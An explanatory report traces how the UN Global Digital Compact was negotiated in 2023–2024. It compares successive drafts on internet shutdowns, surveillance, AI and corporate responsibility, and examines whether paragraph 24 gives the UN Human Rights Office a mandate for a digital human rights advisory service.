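# The UN Human Rights Office, the Global Digital Compact and the digital human rights advisory service

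## The Global Digital Compact and the UN Human Rights Office

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital technology among the member states of the United Nations. World leaders adopted it at the Summit of the Future in New York on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. It covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data governance and artificial intelligence, but leaves out military uses. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* page describes it as the first comprehensive global framework for digital cooperation and the governance of AI. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR, or the Office), which belongs to the UN Secretariat, had no part in adopting the text but had a stake in it, because one paragraph concerns the Office's advice on human rights and technology.

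The Compact is not legally binding. It is part of General Assembly resolution 79/1, and under the UN Charter the Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to states. The Compact contains no penalty for governments that ignore it. The digital rights organisation Access Now complained about this in a late version of the clause on internet shutdowns, in which governments promise to "refrain" from shutdowns but face no consequences if they impose them.

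Some of the law behind the Compact is binding. A state that has ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights must respect freedom of expression online, whatever the Compact says. The Compact's own contribution is political. Diplomats and campaigners can cite it to the governments that agreed to it, and UN bodies can cite it when they ask for staff and money.

### From the 2020 declaration to the drafts

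The idea for the Global Digital Compact grew out of the UN's 75th anniversary. In a 2020 declaration (resolution 75/1), member states committed themselves to "shaping a shared vision on digital cooperation". Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* overview traces the idea further back, to a 2019 report by a panel that advised Secretary-General António Guterres on digital cooperation and to a "roadmap" that Guterres issued the following year. Guterres responded to the declaration in 2021 with a report, *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed a Compact of shared principles for "an open, free and secure digital future for all". The report also proposed a Summit of the Future as the occasion for the Compact, and the General Assembly later scheduled the summit for September 2024.

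In October 2022 the President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden as co-facilitators, to run the negotiations and write the drafts. Between 27 March and 14 June 2023 they heard views in eight thematic sessions, including one on human rights online on 8 May. Guterres's technology envoy accepted written contributions until 30 April, and the Office submitted its own that month. In May Guterres published a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023), whose proposals included a digital human rights advisory mechanism under the Office.

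Rwanda and Sweden summarized the consultations in an issues paper in September 2023. Zambia replaced Rwanda the following month and ran the negotiations with Sweden. The outcome was still open on 15 December 2023, when the two countries wrote in a letter that the Compact would join the Pact "if intergovernmentally agreed" (United Nations, 2023). In February 2024 they published a list of possible elements but did not propose any wording.

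The President of the UN General Assembly (2024) sent the zero draft, the first full text, to all members on 1 April 2024. States commented in writing and at a first reading on 2 and 3 May. Sweden and Zambia circulated revision 1 on 15 May and reported in their covering letter (United Nations, 2024) that many delegations found the zero draft a solid basis for negotiation. Revision 2 came out on 26 June, with lighter language in some places and stronger in others, according to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024). Revision 3 is dated 11 July.

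Companies, technical bodies and civil society groups could speak at online sessions in April, May, June and August. It is doubtful how much these sessions achieved. *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024), an analysis by DNSRF, a research body that studies the internet's domain name system, describes the August session as a series of two-minute statements with no real debate.

### Revision 3 and the silence procedure

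Under the silence procedure, a chair circulates a text, and it counts as agreed without a vote if no state objects before a deadline. The UN General Assembly adopted the method in March 2020, when the pandemic made it hard to meet. Its *Decision 74/544* (2020) allowed the President to circulate draft decisions for at least 72 hours, after which a draft was adopted if no state had objected. The method remained in use after the pandemic. It helps chairs close a negotiation, because a state that dislikes the text has to come forward, but it also lets any one of the 193 members block the text.

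Sweden and Zambia put revision 3 under this procedure on Friday 12 July 2024. The Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024) gives the time for objections as 72 hours, and the deadline fell at 3 p.m. New York time on Tuesday 16 July. Veni Markovski of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, reported on a public mailing list that several objections had come in before the deadline, which broke the silence.

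After the silence was broken, only the paragraphs that had drawn objections went back to negotiation, and only member states took part. Markovski listed some of them: paragraphs on the Internet Governance Forum (a yearly UN meeting open to companies and civil society as well as governments), paragraphs on how to carry out the Compact, and a clause on internet shutdowns. People outside the negotiations had little other information. ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024), dated 19 July, noted that revision 3, unlike the earlier revisions, was still not public.

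It is less certain who objected. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy, wrote in the German domain registry DENIC's bulletin *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) that more than ten states had broken the silence, and named the European Union, the United States, Russia and the G77, the main bloc of developing countries. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024) gives the same count but no names. Two of Kleinwächter's four names are groups rather than states, and the bulletin puts the deadline a day later than the other accounts do, so the list is better read as an informed summary than as an exact record. If it is roughly right, the draft had opponents in several political camps. According to Kleinwächter, Western governments disliked the new institutions and processes in the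 chapters on data, AI and follow-up, and thought the support for the Internet Governance Forum was too weak.

An unofficial copy of revision 4 became public on 28 August. DNSRF understood that it too had gone under silence.

The last obstacle was an amendment to the Pact that Russia and a handful of other states proposed at the Summit. It said that the UN "shall not intervene" in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo moved to take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a vote. The UN's own account, United Nations (2024), calls this consensus, which in UN practice means that no state forced a vote on the text, even if some disliked it. Russia announced that it was distancing itself from the consensus on both the Pact and the Compact,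 the Russian news agency TASS reported. China abstained on the motion, and its foreign ministry welcomed the Compact the next day.

### What the Office may do, and who pays for it

The General Assembly created the post of High Commissioner for Human Rights in December 1993, in resolution 48/141. The resolution is still the Office's general mandate, meaning the tasks and authority that member states have given it. The High Commissioner is to promote and protect all human rights, carry out tasks that UN bodies assign, make recommendations to those bodies, talk with governments, and provide advisory services and technical assistance at the request of the state concerned. Advising governments was therefore part of the job three decades before the Compact, though the clause on advice does not mention companies.

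In the Compact negotiations, this authority allowed the Office only to submit its views, as it did in April 2023, and to advise delegations that wanted advice. It could not table an amendment or object to a draft under the silence procedure, so when it wanted something in the Compact, it had to find governments willing to argue for it. Member states have since restated the general principle in the UN General Assembly's *Mandate creation, implementation and review for an efficient and effective United Nations* (2026), a resolution of 31 March, which says that decisions on mandates are "the exclusive prerogative of Member States" and that secretariats support them.

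The Office is funded by the UN regular budget and by voluntary contributions. All member states must pay into the regular budget through assessed contributions. The Secretary-General proposes how to spend it, an advisory committee reviews the proposal, and states decide in the Assembly's Fifth Committee. ISHR, a Geneva-based organisation that follows this process closely, says the advisory committee regularly cuts human rights budgets. Voluntary contributions come mostly from governments. Donors choose whether to give and how much, and can stop.

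The regular budget, which member states must pay, is in principle the safer source of funding, but it too fell short in 2025. States approved $246 million for the Office, and it received $191.5 million, or about 78 per cent, according to Inter Press Service. It also asked donors for $500 million and received $257.8 million, or about 52 per cent. Swissinfo (2026) attributes the Office's financial trouble to budget cuts by several countries, including the United States, and to late payment by some members. The Office lost roughly 300 of its 2,000 staff. For 2026 it has a regular budget of $224.3 million and is asking donors for another $400 million, UN News (2026) reports. Any new activity has to compete for a share of this money, and one that depends on donations is at a disadvantage.

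States can also assign work without funding it, usually with the phrase "within existing resources", which means that the UN body must pay for the work with money it already has. The United Nations' *Report of the Mandate Implementation Review* (2025) found the phrase in more than 15 per cent of the General Assembly's 2024 resolutions, over four times the rate in 2000, and called the practice unsustainable.

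### Why the verb matters

Delegates spend hours on single verbs because the wording can affect a UN office's authority and funding. The same 2025 review defines a mandate as "a request or directive for action" in the Charter or in a text that states have adopted. *Thoughts on the UN80 mandate review*, from the newsletter casquebleu, explains that mandates give the Secretariat its authority to act and a basis for requesting resources. The UN's budget documents for 2026 cite nearly 4,000 resolutions and other texts for this purpose. An office that can quote a sentence beginning "We request" has a much better case for funding before the Fifth Committee than one that can quote only praise.

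"Request" is the usual verb for giving the Secretariat a job. In the zero draft, for example, states would have requested the Secretary-General to produce a plan for carrying out the Compact within twelve months. "Support" is weaker because it expresses approval, which an office can show to donors, but does not tell anybody to do anything. "Take note of" is weaker still. The UN General Assembly's *Meaning of the terms "takes note of" and "notes"*, adopted in September 2001, describes both terms as neutral, "neither approval nor disapproval".

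The 2001 ruling does not cover "acknowledge", the verb that matters most for the Office in the Compact, so the word has to be read in its ordinary sense. States that acknowledge an activity accept that it exists and probably imply some goodwill towards it, since they could have left it out of the text, but they do not ask for it. Acknowledgement alone would be hard to count as a mandate under the 2025 definition.

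In the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), states "commit to" some actions themselves and "call on" technology companies to take others. The states' promises are not legally binding, and the companies, which did not negotiate the text, are being asked to act.

### Two standards behind the human rights text

Much of the argument over human rights in the Compact was about whether to spell out existing standards. Under one of these, the restriction test, governments may limit many rights, including freedom of expression, but only in ways that are lawful, necessary, proportionate and non-discriminatory.

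Revision 3 named four conditions for internet shutdowns in paragraph 28(d), which is on Markovski's list of contested texts. Suppose a government cuts off mobile internet across a province for two weeks after a riot in one city. It would need a clear law that gives it this power. It would also have to show that the shutdown serves a legitimate aim, such as public order, and that no milder step would have worked. Even then, cutting off hospitals and shops in towns without riots for two weeks would very likely be disproportionate. The shutdown would also be discriminatory if most people in the province belong to a minority and the government leaves the internet on after similar riots elsewhere.

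The other standard is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people against abuses by companies, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. For companies, this means checking their products and operations for harm ("human rights due diligence"), dealing with what they find, and helping to provide a remedy for people they have hurt. The Principles are not a treaty, so a call from states for companies to apply them adds political pressure but no legal duty.

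## What the Office asked for and what the Compact says

### The April 2023 submission

OHCHR's *Submission to the Global Digital Compact* (2023) is the fullest public statement of what the Office wanted. The UN's call for contributions had listed human rights as one theme alongside others such as connectivity and internet governance. The Office wanted human rights to be an "overarching framework" for all of them. A chapter on connectivity would then have to address the discrimination that keeps some people offline, and a chapter on technical standards would have to address designs that make abuses easier.

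The reason was mainly legal. Human rights law already binds states, so a Compact built on it could move straight to how to carry it out. The Office feared that negotiating the same rules again could end in "retrogression", with governments agreeing to less than they had already accepted. It also expected the talks to go more easily if everyone started from shared law.

This argument supports some of the Office's requests better than others, because the submission largely compiles earlier UN documents that differ in standing. Governments themselves adopted the Human Rights Council resolutions that protect encryption. The calls for moratoriums on certain AI and surveillance systems, however, come from the Office's own 2021 and 2022 reports, which no state had to approve, so a government could reject a moratorium without going back on anything it had agreed to.

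Little of the Office's advocacy during the 2024 negotiations is public. The Office gave a report on human rights and new technologies to the Human Rights Council's 56th session in June and July, but it does not seem to have published comments on the Compact's drafts. Ten months after the Compact was adopted, High Commissioner Volker Türk called for putting human rights at the centre of digital change, as UN News reported in *Human rights must anchor the digital age, says UN's Türk* (2025).

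The Human Rights Council, the 47-state body in Geneva to which the Office reports, was also late. Yun and Bichler (2024), the ambassadors of South Korea and Luxembourg, invited states to a meeting on 9 July to discuss what messages the Council's President could send to the negotiators in New York. Revision 3 is dated two days later. Some campaigners took up the Office's points. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, asked the co-facilitators to include the High Commissioner's calls for tighter control of surveillance systems.

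### Human rights as a principle and in a title

The Office got part of its framework from the start. In the United Nations zero draft, "Human rights-based" is one of ten principles that apply to the whole Compact, and the Compact is "anchored in international law and international human rights law". The adopted wording is "anchored in international law, including international human rights law". The change is harmless because human rights law is part of international law.

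Revision 1, the United Nations text of 15 May, clearly improved Objective 3. The objective had been to foster "an inclusive, open, safe, and secure digital space", which a government that censors heavily could have accepted in the name of safety. The revision added that this space "respects, protects and promotes human rights", and the phrase remained in the objective's title in the adopted Compact.

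The same revision removed "fulfill" from states' promise in the zero draft to "promote, respect, protect and fulfill" human rights in the digital space. In human rights law, fulfilling a right means taking positive steps towards it, for example by paying for internet access in poor districts. The later drafts and the Compact keep the other three verbs.

The Compact applies human rights unevenly beyond its principles. The Office had asked for a "comprehensive human rights-based approach" to expanding access, but in the United Nations text of revision 3, the chapters on access and on the digital economy do not mention human rights. The civil society brief that ECNL published that July complained that human rights law was not "consistently mainstreamed throughout the text" of the draft. Human rights became a principle for the whole Compact, but most of the detailed human rights commitments remained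 in a separate chapter, roughly the arrangement the Office had hoped to avoid.

### Internet shutdowns

The Office wanted a near-absolute rule against shutdowns. It asked governments to refrain from "the full range of Internet shutdowns", because it regards disrupting internet or phone networks as inherently disproportionate. It also wanted companies to use every lawful means to prevent shutdowns that governments order them to carry out, and to disclose the disruptions. No draft of the Compact up to revision 3 adopted the request about companies.

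In the zero draft, states promised to refrain from shutdowns and to make sure that "any restrictions" met the restriction test, with all four conditions written out. The United Nations text of revision 2 widened the promise to "measures that target Internet access" and expressly applied the test to limits on "access to Internet services and freedom of expression". Revision 3 kept all of this.

The test disappeared in the closed talks after states broke the silence. Fiona Alexander circulated revision 4, dated 27 August, on an ICANN mailing list, where Kleinwächter gave 29 August as the new deadline for objections. DNSRF found that the four conditions were no longer in the text and that restrictions now had to be in "accordance with national legislation, compliant with international law". The adopted Compact omits that clause too. In paragraph 29(d), states promise only to "refrain from Internet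 shutdowns and measures targeting Internet access".

Access Now considers that the shutdown language "diminished in later drafts". The adopted clause did lose the standard for judging measures, which matters when a government can plausibly describe a measure as something less than a shutdown. But the clause has no exceptions, and in that respect it is closer to the Office's request than the zero draft was.

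Hardly any state explained in public why it wanted the test removed. DNSRF's explanation, as an observer, is that such language makes "weak and non-democracies" uncomfortable. The clause in revision 4 is a better clue to their motives, because it would have made each government's own legislation the first standard. That fits the concern with national sovereignty that NYU Center on International Cooperation's *A new era in digital governance* discusses in its account of the negotiations. It also fits the amendment on domestic jurisdiction that Russia later proposed at the Summit.

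The published statements help less. Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) lists governments' requests, including one from the G77 and China, Iran, Nigeria and Switzerland for a clear reference to the World Summit on the Information Society, the UN's internet summit of 2003 and 2005. Such lists seldom give the reasons for the requests. The European Union's *EU Statement* (2024), delivered on 1 July, calls for a "free, inclusive, open, safe, secure, and equitable digital future", wording general enough to fit any of the drafts.

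### A blocked messaging app

Suppose, three days before an election, a government orders mobile operators to block one messaging app nationwide until the results are in. The rest of the internet still works. Ministers cite rumours on the app about violence at polling stations, and a telecoms law lets them suspend any service to protect public order. The opposition does most of its organising on this app.

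The government would deny that this is a shutdown. The Office's 2022 report on shutdowns counts the blocking of messaging services as one, but the zero draft doesn't define the term. The dispute would hardly matter under that draft, because "any restrictions" had to pass the test. A diplomat could object first on legality, because a law this vague gives people little idea of when ministers may use it. The diplomat could then argue that the block was unnecessary, because the government could have published corrections or asked the company to limit mass forwarding. The block also cuts off millions of people, including reporters and election observers, to stop rumours that may be circulating in a few groups, and it hurts one side of the election far more than the other. The government would have to justify the block despite these objections, and it might succeed if, say, mobs were directing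 attacks through the app and the company refused to help.

Under the adopted wording, if blocking an app is a measure "targeting Internet access", the government has broken a promise that has no exceptions, so the rumours do not excuse the block. The government will reply that everybody still has internet access and only one service is missing. The drafting history helps its case, because Revision 3 had separate phrases for "Internet access" and "access to Internet services", and states deleted the one about services.

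The diplomat would do better with paragraph 23(d), which first appeared in revision 2. There, states promise not to restrict "the free flow of information and ideas" in ways that conflict with their obligations under international law. For a party to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, those obligations already include legality, necessity and proportionality, so the diplomat can raise much the same questions, though less directly. The argument is weaker against China and Malaysia, which have not ratified the Covenant. The zero draft would have committed all 193 members to the four conditions, at least politically, whichever treaties they had ratified. Dropping that commitment was probably the most serious practical loss in the human rights text.

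Revision 4 would have suited the government better still, because it could have begun its defence with its own telecoms law.

### Surveillance, encryption and AI

The Office said police should get around the encryption of someone's private messages only with case-by-case permission from an independent judicial body, and only in connection with serious crimes or serious threats to security. It asked states to control exports of surveillance technology and to halt the sale and use of hacking tools, and of biometric systems that identify people in public places, until adequate safeguards exist.

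None of this reached the zero draft, but its clause on surveillance and encryption did require laws in these areas to be consistent with "international standards and norms" on privacy, freedom of expression, due process, access to information and effective recourse. Six weeks later, revision 1 required only "compliance with international law", and the Compact kept that wording. The list was therefore cut while outsiders could still read the drafts, before the closed talks of the summer.

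The new wording gives campaigners a weaker basis for their arguments, even though "compliance" is firmer than "consistent" and international law includes the right to privacy. "Standards and norms" can include the Human Rights Council's non-binding resolutions on encryption, whereas a government can argue that "international law" covers only rules that bind it. In its brief, ECNL objected that the clause did not refer specifically to human rights law. It asked for a commitment to refrain from mass surveillance and for the principles of legality, legitimacy, necessity and proportionality to apply to targeted surveillance.

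Some of that language appeared elsewhere. Revision 2 added a commitment to the data chapter that the collection and processing of data be "proportionate for necessary, explicit and legitimate purposes", and revision 3 kept it. The zero draft had required only that such practices be transparent, secure and in line with international law. The commitment makes no exception for data that governments collect, so a critic of a surveillance programme could cite it, though the chapter is about data governance, not policing.

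From the beginning, OHCHR's requests on AI went well beyond the Compact's text. OHCHR asked states to "expressly ban" AI applications that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. It also wanted moratoriums on the sale and use of high-risk systems until safeguards were in place, and a separate moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as cameras that match the faces of passers-by against a database. The zero draft contained no ban or moratorium. Its AI chapter dealt mostly with institutions: a scientific panel, an annual dialogue among governments and experts, and a fund.

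The zero draft would have limited AI surveillance indirectly, by committing states to "adhere to" UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which rules out AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. Revision 1 cited the Recommendation merely as an example of "voluntary instruments", and by revision 3 states were only "taking into account" such frameworks. In return, the AI chapter gained a general commitment to respect human rights law, and revision 3 added "robust human oversight of AI systems", but neither would stop a city from buying live facial recognition.

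Like the Office, the London-based organisation Global Partners Digital wanted more from the Compact. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft* (2024), it asked states to name particular uses of AI that should stop and called for stronger language on shutdowns.

### Companies, remedy and the Human Rights Council

The Office did best in the paragraphs on safeguards and companies. It had asked states to adopt measures "mandating effective human rights due diligence by technology companies" and to remove barriers that keep victims out of court. In the zero draft, states promised "appropriate safeguards" against harm to human rights from digital technology, without specifying them. Revision 1 added human rights due diligence, and revision 2 added "effective oversight and remedy mechanisms". Both are in paragraph 23(b) of the Compact.

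Paragraph 23(a) improved too. Under the zero draft, national legislation was to comply with international law. Revision 1 added an explicit reference to human rights law, and revision 2 extended the promise from the legislation to its "development and implementation". A state whose police ignore a decent data protection act would fall short of revision 2 but perhaps not of the zero draft.

Paragraph 23(b) still falls short of the Office's request, because a government could comply by carrying out due diligence in its own agencies while leaving it voluntary for companies. Paragraph 25 addresses companies directly, and the changes to it are mixed. The zero draft called on companies to "incorporate human rights law and principles". From revision 2 on, the text calls on them to "respect international human rights and principles", omitting the word "law". Revision 1 removed a reference to assessing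 the effects on children's rights. The references to due diligence, impact assessments and access to remedy remained, as did the call for companies to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles. From revision 2 on, paragraph 22 also calls on the private sector to "apply" the Principles, whereas the matching paragraph of the zero draft cited them only as an outline of roles and responsibilities.

Later drafts also dropped "violations" from the zero draft's call for companies to be accountable for "violations and abuses". This is probably not a retreat. In UN usage, states commit violations, because treaties bind them, and companies commit abuses.

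The closing paragraphs of the Compact give the Human Rights Council a weaker role than the early drafts did. In the zero draft and revision 1, states recognised its role in "tracking progress" towards a safe and open digital space. In revision 3 and the Compact, they recognise its role, "within its existing mandate", in fostering such a space. The Council can still debate shutdowns or question a government about surveillance, but the High-Level Political Forum and the Economic and Social Council, UN bodies that deal mainly with development, will review progress on the Compact. The passage on the Office's general role also became weaker, changing from recognising its role "in supporting all stakeholders" to acknowledging its support on human rights matters.

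### How campaigners judged the wording

Civil society's assessments of the Compact grew harsher over the summer, then much more favourable in September. In April, Global Partners Digital applauded the treatment of human rights as a cross-cutting principle. Its June paper, *GPD responds to Revision 1 of the Global Digital Compact* (2024), calls that draft "a positive development" but asks for important changes. The joint brief of July found the coverage of human rights law too weak and too uneven. In August, after the release of revision 4, Manushya Foundation (2024), a Thailand-based human rights group, called the Compact "a love letter to authoritarian control".

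After the Compact was adopted, ARTICLE 19's *UN: Global Digital Compact must build a truly collaborative digital future*, a joint statement, welcomed the application of the human rights framework to digital technologies but asked for more concrete commitments. In CIVICUS's interview *The Global Digital Compact could have been stronger on human rights*, a campaigner called the emphasis on human rights "a major victory", but found the text weak on accountability and could not tell how groups' submissions had affected it.

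Campaigners could welcome the Compact without taking back their earlier criticism. In the summer, they were comparing each draft with the previous one and still hoped to change it. By late September the text was final and they wanted governments to honour it, which would have been hard to demand after calling it worthless. Some of the praise goes too far. The CIVICUS interviewee credits the Compact with mentioning the need for strong encryption, but the encryption clause requires only that laws comply with international law.

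The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's later assessment, *Unpacking the Global Digital Compact* (2026), is less favorable. It concludes that the wording grew vaguer as negotiators looked for consensus, and criticizes the absence of the restriction test on mass surveillance. The drafts do show vaguer wording on shutdowns and surveillance, but paragraph 23 became more specific over the same months.

The missing principles soon came up again in another UN negotiation. In 2025 states began work on a text for the twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society, and its first draft required any restrictions on rights to meet the principles of legality, necessity and proportionality. GDRC (2025), a coalition of digital rights groups, welcomed this and asked states to also commit to stop using technologies "fundamentally incompatible with human rights".

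## The proposed advisory service and the mandate in paragraph 24

### The 2023 proposal

Paragraph 24 of the Compact grew out of a single sentence in Guterres's 2023 policy brief. He proposed that member states "commit to establishing a digital human rights advisory mechanism" and that the Office facilitate it. The mechanism would give practical guidance on human rights and technology, building on the work of the UN's existing human rights bodies and experts. It would also showcase good practice and convene governments, companies and others to look for "effective and coherent responses to legislative or regulatory issues".

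Convening was perhaps the most ambitious part. If four neighbouring countries were each writing rules for the same video platform, for example, a UN office could bring together their regulators, the company and local campaigners before the countries passed conflicting laws. Guterres also wanted the mechanism to help prepare an annual Digital Cooperation Forum, a new meeting where governments, companies and civil society would review progress on the Compact.

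Guterres argued that decades of underinvestment had left public institutions in most countries "ill-equipped to assess and respond to digital challenges", and that very few could compete with companies for skilled staff. That is a good reason to offer governments expert help. But the proposal left open who would pay for the mechanism, who could ask it for advice and how many people it would need.

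Outside organisations described the service differently. Global Partners Digital (2023) welcomed an "OHCHR advisory board", while IFLA's *UN Secretary-General’s Policy Brief on the Global Digital Compact*, a commentary from the international library federation, describes a mechanism "connected to the Human Rights Council". A board normally has outside members, and the Council consists of governments, so either arrangement would have been quite different from a team of UN staff answering questions.

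The Office did not ask for such a mechanism in its submission to the Compact process. The UN document containing the policy brief is dated 25 April 2023, five days before contributions closed, so the Office and Guterres's staff were working on their texts at about the same time. The submission does not show that the Office opposed the idea or that it originated it.

### From a request to an acknowledgement

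The wording changed in every draft up to revision 3, and once more before states adopted the Compact. The table compares the versions. The entries for revision 4 and the draft of 6 September are inferred from what participants reported about those texts.

| Text | What states do | New body? | Who may ask for advice | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy brief, 2023 | "Commit to establishing" the mechanism | Yes, with OHCHR as facilitator | Not stated | Not stated |
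| Zero draft, 1 April 2024 (paragraph 22) | "Request" a proposal from the Secretary-General | Only if the General Assembly agrees | Governments, the private sector and relevant stakeholders | Not stated |
| Revision 1, 15 May | "Support" the Secretary-General's call | Yes, a service within OHCHR | Governments, the private sector and other relevant stakeholders | Donors ("voluntary resources") |
| Revision 2, 26 June | "Take note of" OHCHR's ongoing efforts | Yes, but as part of OHCHR's own efforts | Governments, the private sector and other stakeholders | OHCHR, from "existing resources" |
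| Revision 3, 11 July | "Acknowledge" OHCHR's ongoing efforts | No mention of establishing one | Governments, the private sector and other stakeholders | OHCHR and donors ("existing and voluntary resources") |
| Revision 4, 27 August, and draft of 6 September | Probably "acknowledge" | Probably as adopted | Probably no list | Probably donors |
| Compact, 22 September (paragraph 24) | "Acknowledge" OHCHR's ongoing efforts | No, the service stays "within existing mandate" | No list | Donors ("voluntary resources") |

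The UN zero draft reduced the mechanism to providing only practical guidance on request. It dropped the showcasing and convening, which no later draft restored. States no longer promised to create a mechanism, but would have asked the Secretary-General to propose a "UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service" to the General Assembly's 79th session, which opened that September. The Assembly could have rejected the proposal. The draft did not name OHCHR, so the service might have been placed in another part of the UN.

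Still, a formal proposal would have forced a decision on staff and money. In Revision 3, states asked the Secretary-General for such a proposal for a separate new office for digital technology. *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found* (Surasky, 2024) quotes the details they wanted, which included the office's structure, location, resources and staffing. After the zero draft, states never asked for a comparable plan for the advisory service.

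In the United Nations text of revision 1, states merely supported Guterres's call for the service, but the draft specified that it would sit within OHCHR and that donors would pay for it. The service would also no longer need the Assembly to approve a separate proposal, so the Office could have started as soon as it had raised some money. This text was arguably better than the zero draft for starting quickly, but it was worse for securing permanent posts, because donors can stop giving.

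The wording on the advisory service was weakest in Revision 2. Digital Watch described it as "lighter language", which is fair, since taking note is neutral in UN usage. The United Nations text now presented the service as part of OHCHR's "ongoing efforts", work that the Office was doing on its own account, rather than as something that Guterres had called for and states supported. Providing it "within existing resources" would have forced the Office to take staff or funds from other work.

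The United Nations text of revision 3 was better in some respects. "Acknowledge" is slightly more favourable than "take note of", and "existing and voluntary resources" let the Office combine its own budget with new donations. In exchange, the draft dropped the word "establishment" and replaced the formal name with "an advisory service on human rights in the digital space". The mention of voluntary financing was an improvement on revision 2, which had offered no new money, although Surasky lists it among the draft's financial setbacks.

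The adopted paragraph is again less generous. Revision 3 mentioned "existing" resources as well as voluntary ones, but the Compact uses "existing" to describe the mandate and mentions only "voluntary resources". This wording does not forbid the Office to assign regular-budget staff to the service. But if the Office asks the Fifth Committee, where states decide on the budget, to fund posts, any delegate can answer that states agreed on voluntary funding. The Compact also drops the list of recipients, which matters more for companies and campaigners than for governments.

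### Dating the last changes

The final wording very probably dates from the closed talks between 11 July and 27 August. Alexander (2024), in *Latest on GDC*, sent the draft of 6 September to an ICANN mailing list. Jordan Carter, who works for the body that runs Australia's internet domain, replied that the draft had two main changes from revision 4, one to the clause on internet shutdowns and the other to a single word in paragraph 31(f). Justin Fair of the US State Department confirmed that the co-facilitators had changed only two paragraphs of revision 4 before passing the text to the President of the General Assembly.

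Paragraph 24 was therefore the same in revision 4 as in the September draft. States could in theory have changed it in the two weeks before the Summit, but Fair wrote that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were concentrating on the Pact.

Only contested paragraphs went back to negotiation after revision 3, so at least one state probably objected to paragraph 24 or traded it for something else. The published accounts do not list the paragraph, or the words "within existing mandate", among the main disputes. Surasky adds Canada, New Zealand and Australia to the states that broke the silence, and describes internet governance, AI governance and follow-up as the more important subjects of complaint.

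### Support and resistance

Global Partners Digital thought in 2023 that the service could make the work of the Office and the Human Rights Council better known, which it considered long overdue. IFLA counted the service among the good points of the policy brief.

In a joint brief of 19 July 2024, published by ECNL (2024), civil society organisations complained of "inadequate support" for OHCHR, regretted that the reference to the service "has been weakened" and urged states to recognise its usefulness. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation also criticised OHCHR's reduced role in revision 3. It said the Compact was supposed to create the service, which was meant to help states apply international human rights law. Guterres had planned this in 2023, but even the zero draft would only have started a process that might lead to such a service.

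The complaint that the text was weakened is right when revision 3 is compared with revision 1, in which states had expressed support. It is less clearly right when the comparison is with revision 2, which had a weaker verb and no new money. The campaigners accepted that funding would be voluntary, and themselves described the service as "voluntarily funded".

The governments that resisted are much harder to identify. No published statement identifies a government that asked for the weaker verb or for the deletion of the recipients, so their reasons are unknown. Digital Watch's *(3rd meeting) Global Digital Compact* (2024) covers a 5 April session on the zero draft, but an AI system generated it from the recording, and Digital Watch warns that it may be inaccurate. Inferring a state's position from its bloc would also be unreliable, because Surasky reports clashes even within groups such as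 the G77 and China.

People outside government did make a general case against new bodies. DNSRF analysed the written contributions to the first consultation and found repeated pleas not to duplicate existing processes, especially in forums that only governments control. In its *Statement to the GDC Rev1 Meeting* (2024), the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism, a group of internet organisations, welcomed the reduced duplication of forums in revision 1. Global Partners Digital, which supported the service, shared this concern. In 2023 it saw no strong reason for a Digital Cooperation Forum when the Internet Governance Forum already existed. Its *GPD submission to GDC zero draft* (2024) recommended that the UN assess the effects on human rights before setting up any new governance body.

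None of these objections was aimed at the advisory service, and they apply to it only in part. Two forums duplicate each other when the same diplomats have to attend both and may reach conflicting conclusions. An advisory team does not negotiate, but its advice can still duplicate advice from other bodies. The policy brief suggested that UNESCO and the World Health Organization could help with guidelines and impact assessments for AI in particular sectors, so a health ministry buying diagnostic software might have been able to ask either the WHO or the advisory service.

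Cost was also a reasonable concern, since every new UN service needs managers, office space and fundraisers, and the Office was short of money even for its older tasks. But revision 1 had already addressed much of this concern by placing the service inside an existing office and having donors fund it. The worry about new bodies and costs therefore does not explain the weaker verb in revision 2 well.

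It fits the July funding language somewhat better, because the changes affected other fields as well as human rights. Revision 3 also turned financial support for the Internet Governance Forum into "voluntary funding". According to Surasky, the revision replaced a request for a global AI fund with an invitation to the Secretary-General to develop financing options.

### Does paragraph 24 give the Office a mandate?

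One argument for calling paragraph 24 a mandate is that the General Assembly adopted the Compact without a vote, so the acknowledgement of an advisory service comes from the whole membership, even though Russia distanced itself afterwards. The UN Secretariat also treats the paragraph as something to carry out. The United Nations' *Objective 3.2* page, part of an online tracker of the Compact, lists it as an action with OHCHR as the lead entity. GDRC, the coalition of digital rights groups, argued in October 2025 that paragraphs 24 and 69 recognise the Office's "leadership role in digital governance".

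These points show recognition, which is useful to the Office, but not that states gave it a task. Under the UN's 2025 definition, a mandate needs a request or directive, and paragraph 24 contains neither. Revision 3 uses the verb "request" elsewhere, to ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint co-facilitators for talks on a scientific panel on AI and to ask the Secretary-General for the proposal on a digital technology office. The tracker cannot supply a mandate either, because the Secretariat runs it and member states have reserved decisions on mandates for themselves.

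If the Office closed the service next month, campaigners would be angry and donors might want their money back, but the Office would not have disobeyed the Assembly, which only acknowledged its efforts. If states had asked the Office to provide advice and report on it after two years, the Office would have to explain to 193 governments why it had ignored their request.

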